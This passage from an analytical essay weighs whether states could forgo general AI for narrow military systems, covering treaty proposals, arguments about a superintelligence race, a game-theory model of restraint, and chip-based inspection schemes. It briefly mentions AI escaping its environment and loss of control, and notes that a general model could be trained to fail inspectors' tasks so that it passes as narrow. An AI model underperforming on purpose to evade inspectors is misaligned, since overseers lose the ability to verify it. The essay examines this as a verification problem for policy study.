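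*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, is stricter. According to Aguirre, it would put all frontier development under a single international body and rely on outright bans. The banned systems include AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its environment. The bans wouldn't affect a missile seeker, but they would probably rule out an agent that breaks into computer networks. Aguirre supports the plan but thinks it needs more political will than his own plan does.

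In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly break the ban. An army could still train the image-recognition program in the example, which needs about 400,000 times fewer operations than the limit, but not a new frontier model for its planners.

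All these proposals would therefore leave narrow weapons mostly alone, but they differ in how much general AI they would allow. Aguirre even wants people to combine limited systems into larger ones that are general and highly capable, provided that people can understand and control the combined system.

### General AI as an inventor of weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a state without the most advanced AI would be helpless against one that had it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A state could then run billions of automated scientists and engineers and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. On this view, the main military value of general AI is inventing new weapons and the factories to make them, and steering drones and reading images are minor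 uses.

Comparing performance on existing jobs can't answer this argument, because narrow systems might match general ones at every task an army does today and still be no help against a weapon that doesn't yet exist. A state could build narrow tools for research too, such as programs that predict the shapes of molecules. But someone has to decide which molecules to study and notice when a strange result suggests a different project, and researchers can't list such decisions in advance.

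Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War. The coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army but had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might allow a state to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent could launch them.

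The war is good evidence that a large lead in weapons already in service can be decisive. It is weaker evidence about how fast a lead in research becomes a lead in deployed weapons, because the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. The Iraqi forces were also unusually passive.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also argue that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage. But they conclude that a state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it could deter states from racing for dominance.

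A state without superintelligence may have some protection, because it can threaten to destroy a rival's project to build it. It needs spies who can tell when the rival is close and weapons that can reach the rival's computers. General models are already the best tools for some of the hacking involved, so a state that gave them up would find it harder to carry out the threat quietly. It would still have missiles, but firing them at another nuclear power's territory could start the war it was trying to avoid.

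### What slows an invention down

Inventing a weapon is only one part of getting it into service. Suppose a new missile takes three years to design and seven more to test, manufacture and teach crews to use. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the whole project still takes just over seven years. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots will speed up the rest. If they double its speed, the project takes about three and a half years, which is a large gain but much less than his forecast requires. (The figures are invented.)

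The answer also depends on having the robots. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile, and he cites Israel's defence against about 300 Iranian missiles and drones in 2024 as a sign of what good technology can do. In 2026 the United States ran short of interceptors in its war with Iran and could not replace them quickly, although it led the world in AI.

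Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that an opponent's unpredictability limits the value of intelligence. If a defender can guard only one of three mountain passes and chooses by rolling a die, an attacker finds an unguarded pass two-thirds of the time, and no amount of intelligence improves those odds. Weisiger also points out that Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have ended with its army surrounded. An AGI might have identified the best gamble, but the plan would still have been risky.

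This argument is convincing about playing a given game well, but less so about changing the game, which is what Aschenbrenner expects. An attacker that invents a cheap way to see which pass has guards wins every time. Weisiger replies that opponents respond. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jammers and nets. An army would also have to keep replacing its best equipment because the enemy would target it.

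Weisiger thinks cyber operations are the most likely exception, and the tests on simulated networks support him. A software weapon needs no factory, and its owner can copy it at once. He still expects air gaps, which separate critical systems from outside networks, to protect those systems because attackers have no reliable way across. Stuxnet did cross an air gap, but only after long preparation for a single target.

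Nuclear weapons set the firmest limit on the advantage a rival could gain from general AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not make a disarming first strike reliable. Like the conventional pre-emption that Nitze proposed, the strike would have to be nearly perfect, but nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys or move launchers at random.

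Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to turn a society against itself. Giving up general AI would not protect a state from these threats if other people still had it. A state might even want general models for its defence, for example to recognise a new pathogen quickly.

Falling behind could also make a nuclear arsenal more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that weaker states that are losing ground may be tempted to automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as "dead hand". A state that gave up general AI and came to doubt its conventional forces might also automate its launch decisions.

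### First to invent or first to adopt

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that national power depends less on inventing a general-purpose technology than on spreading it through the economy. The bank UBS's account of his work gives the example of steam power, in which Britain led early but later lost its dominance to the United States and Germany.

Two analysts applied similar reasoning to AGI in their 2025 article *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, as Semafor reported in *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025). They compare AI to electricity. Volta built the first battery in 1799 and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have power outlets until many years later, and no single country captured the benefits. The analysts want the US government to train officials, repair its data systems and use existing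 AI instead of rushing towards a goal that nobody can define.

A country that gets a new model first can still be later to adopt it widely. Suppose one country has a new model today but needs 24 months to bring it into general use. A rival gets an equivalent model six months later and needs only 12 months. The rival reaches general use 18 months from now, six months before the first country.

The article judged that the best models of 2025 still had most of the weaknesses of 2022 and that GPT-5 was an ordinary improvement. That judgement now looks dated, because by the end of 2026 OpenAI's models were taking over simulated company networks that earlier models could not. The article's argument about adoption doesn't depend on that judgement, but it would fail if Aschenbrenner is right that the first country to build superintelligence can use its lead to get further ahead.

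Arguments from adoption support using general AI, though they are sometimes used to show that a state can do without it. Ding's subject is general-purpose technology, which is valuable because it is useful nearly everywhere. His argument supports letting someone else build the first AGI and then adopting general models quickly. A state that kept only narrow systems would lose the benefits Ding describes.

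### A game of restraint

Whether a state can safely hold back depends on what its rival does, and a simple game shows how. Two states each choose whether to race for general AI or hold back and use narrow systems. General AI adds 100 units of military value. Narrow AI supplies a share f of that. Racing costs the racer 30 in expected harm, from accidents or loss of control. Holding back while the rival races costs 60. All the numbers are invented. One state's results are:

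| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, f = 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| Hold back, f = 0.5 | 50 | −10 |
| Race | 70 | 70 |

If f is 0.8 and the rival holds back, the state does better by holding back too, since 80 is more than 70. If the rival races, it does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If f is 0.5, both states race, because racing is better whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint is possible only if f is at least 0.7.

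A state that holds back alone isn't safe in either case. With f at 0.8, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 20 + 60q from restraint and 70 from racing. Good narrow systems therefore make restraint possible, but a state should hold back only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%.

These results depend heavily on several assumptions, including that a state gains no extra reward from being the only one with general AI. If sole possession were worth more than 10 additional units, mutual restraint would break down even with f at 0.8. Aschenbrenner thinks this reward is enormous and Weisiger thinks it is modest, which explains much of their disagreement.

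The loss a state would suffer from racing matters as much as f. With f at 0.8, a state should hold back even if its rival races, provided that loss would exceed 80. Tegmark believes the winner of the race would lose everything, which implies a loss at least that high. The quality of narrow systems hardly matters to someone who accepts this, but someone who puts the loss at 30 needs to know f quite accurately.

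The game also assumes that racing harms only the state that races, but a loss of control would probably hurt both countries. If each state that races lowers both states' payoffs by 30 and f is 0.5, both still race, but they get 40 each instead of the 50 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives both states a reason to want a treaty with penalties. In the original version, both get 70 by racing, so neither would want one.

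The fixed penalty of 60 for holding back alone is also questionable, because a rival's general AI shouldn't do much damage if narrow systems are nearly as good. Suppose the penalty is instead three times the value lost by using narrow AI instead of general AI, which is still 60 when f is 0.8. Holding back alone then becomes at least as good as racing once f reaches 0.925. So a state could safely hold back alone, but only if its narrow systems were very good substitutes for general AI.

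In practice, f varies by task. It is high for steering a drone at a marked vehicle and low for breaking into well-defended software. It can also fall over time, because general AI may add new kinds of military value that no narrow system supplies.

### What rivals can expect of each other in 2026

A state that needs to be 83% confident in its rival's restraint currently has little reason to be. According to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump declared in September 2026 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would continue to. Lawfare quotes a statement that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between AI and people. In terms of the game, this means that the 30 is smaller than the 60.

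Not all American officials believe AGI is close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For such officials, winning means that other countries rely on American chips and models. This differs from the race Aschenbrenner describes, but it still depends on general AI.

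China's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention AGI. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to bring computing power under central control, which a state-led AGI project would need. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. But several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and Chinese military bodies have sought general models from DeepSeek. China may therefore be pursuing general AI without racing to superintelligence.

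The laboratories differ on how fast AI should advance. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August called for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei, whose earlier strategy Tegmark attacked, argued in September for a slower pace. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. None of these proposals would require a company or a state to give up general models.

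Some of the mistrust may be mistaken. Transformer's article argues that American companies have exaggerated the race, often to win contracts or avoid regulation, and that their claims could become self-fulfilling. In the game, two states that would rather hold back will race if each thinks the other probably will. Talks could help reduce this mistrust. Transformer reported that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, and by late September they had agreed to hold them, according to Axios.

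### What inspectors could check

Inspections could provide some of the confidence that statements don't. Suppose a state with f = 0.8 thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is holding back. If inspectors who would detect a secret programme 70% of the time find nothing, that chance rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83%, which is just enough for the state to hold back too.

Hardware offers the most ways to monitor and enforce an agreement to give up general AI. Aguirre notes that one company makes the machines needed to print advanced AI chips and that another manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Each chip could carry a secret digital key with which it signs messages. If a station sends a chip a message and receives a signed reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km, because no signal travels faster than light. Chips could also be built to connect only to others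 on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that arms control can work for AGI. Past agreements relied on visible tests, quantities or use, and AGI, as an information technology, offers few of these. States have no agreement on automation, which made precision-guided weapons and missile defence possible. This warning is fair for software, but it seems too pessimistic about training frontier models, which takes large buildings full of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

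The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't show whether it is narrow. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. AlphaGo Zero, which only plays Go, took roughly 3 × 10²³ by Epoch AI's estimate. A limit set between these two figures would ban the Go program and allow the general-purpose language model.

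The origin of a specialised model is even harder to check, since its makers may have distilled it from a general one. Aguirre's cap covers the total computation "going into" a model's output, which could include the computation spent on the general model. To enforce that, inspectors would need to know where the training data came from. Aguirre describes chips that could prove which data and how much computation went into a model. But a weapon's training data reveals which targets it can and can't recognise, so an army has a strong reason to keep that data secret.

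Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the RAND collection that military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or watermarks. That might help inspectors find military systems, but those systems could still be general.

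Inspectors could test a system by giving it tasks outside its declared purpose. If a missile seeker can summarize a report well, it is not narrow. Failing these tasks proves much less, because the owner can train a general model to refuse them or wrap it in software that blocks them. The size of the computer is better evidence. If a drone's module has 4 gigabytes of memory and each parameter takes half a byte, it can hold at most 8 billion parameters. That rules out a frontier model, but not a small general one.

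Aschenbrenner objects that a state could break out of any treaty too easily. The time it would take depends on how many chips the state has for permitted uses. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days and one of 10²⁷ in about 290 days. If the chips were in separate clusters that could not connect, the state would first have to move or rewire them, which inspectors might notice. Other states would then have weeks or months to respond, but they could use that time only if they could still build general AI themselves.

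Models that already exist would be easy to hide. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A state could hand over every registered copy and keep another in a safe, where inspectors would be unlikely to find it. Running the model at scale would require many chips, which inspectors could look for, but a small intelligence unit could use it on a few machines.
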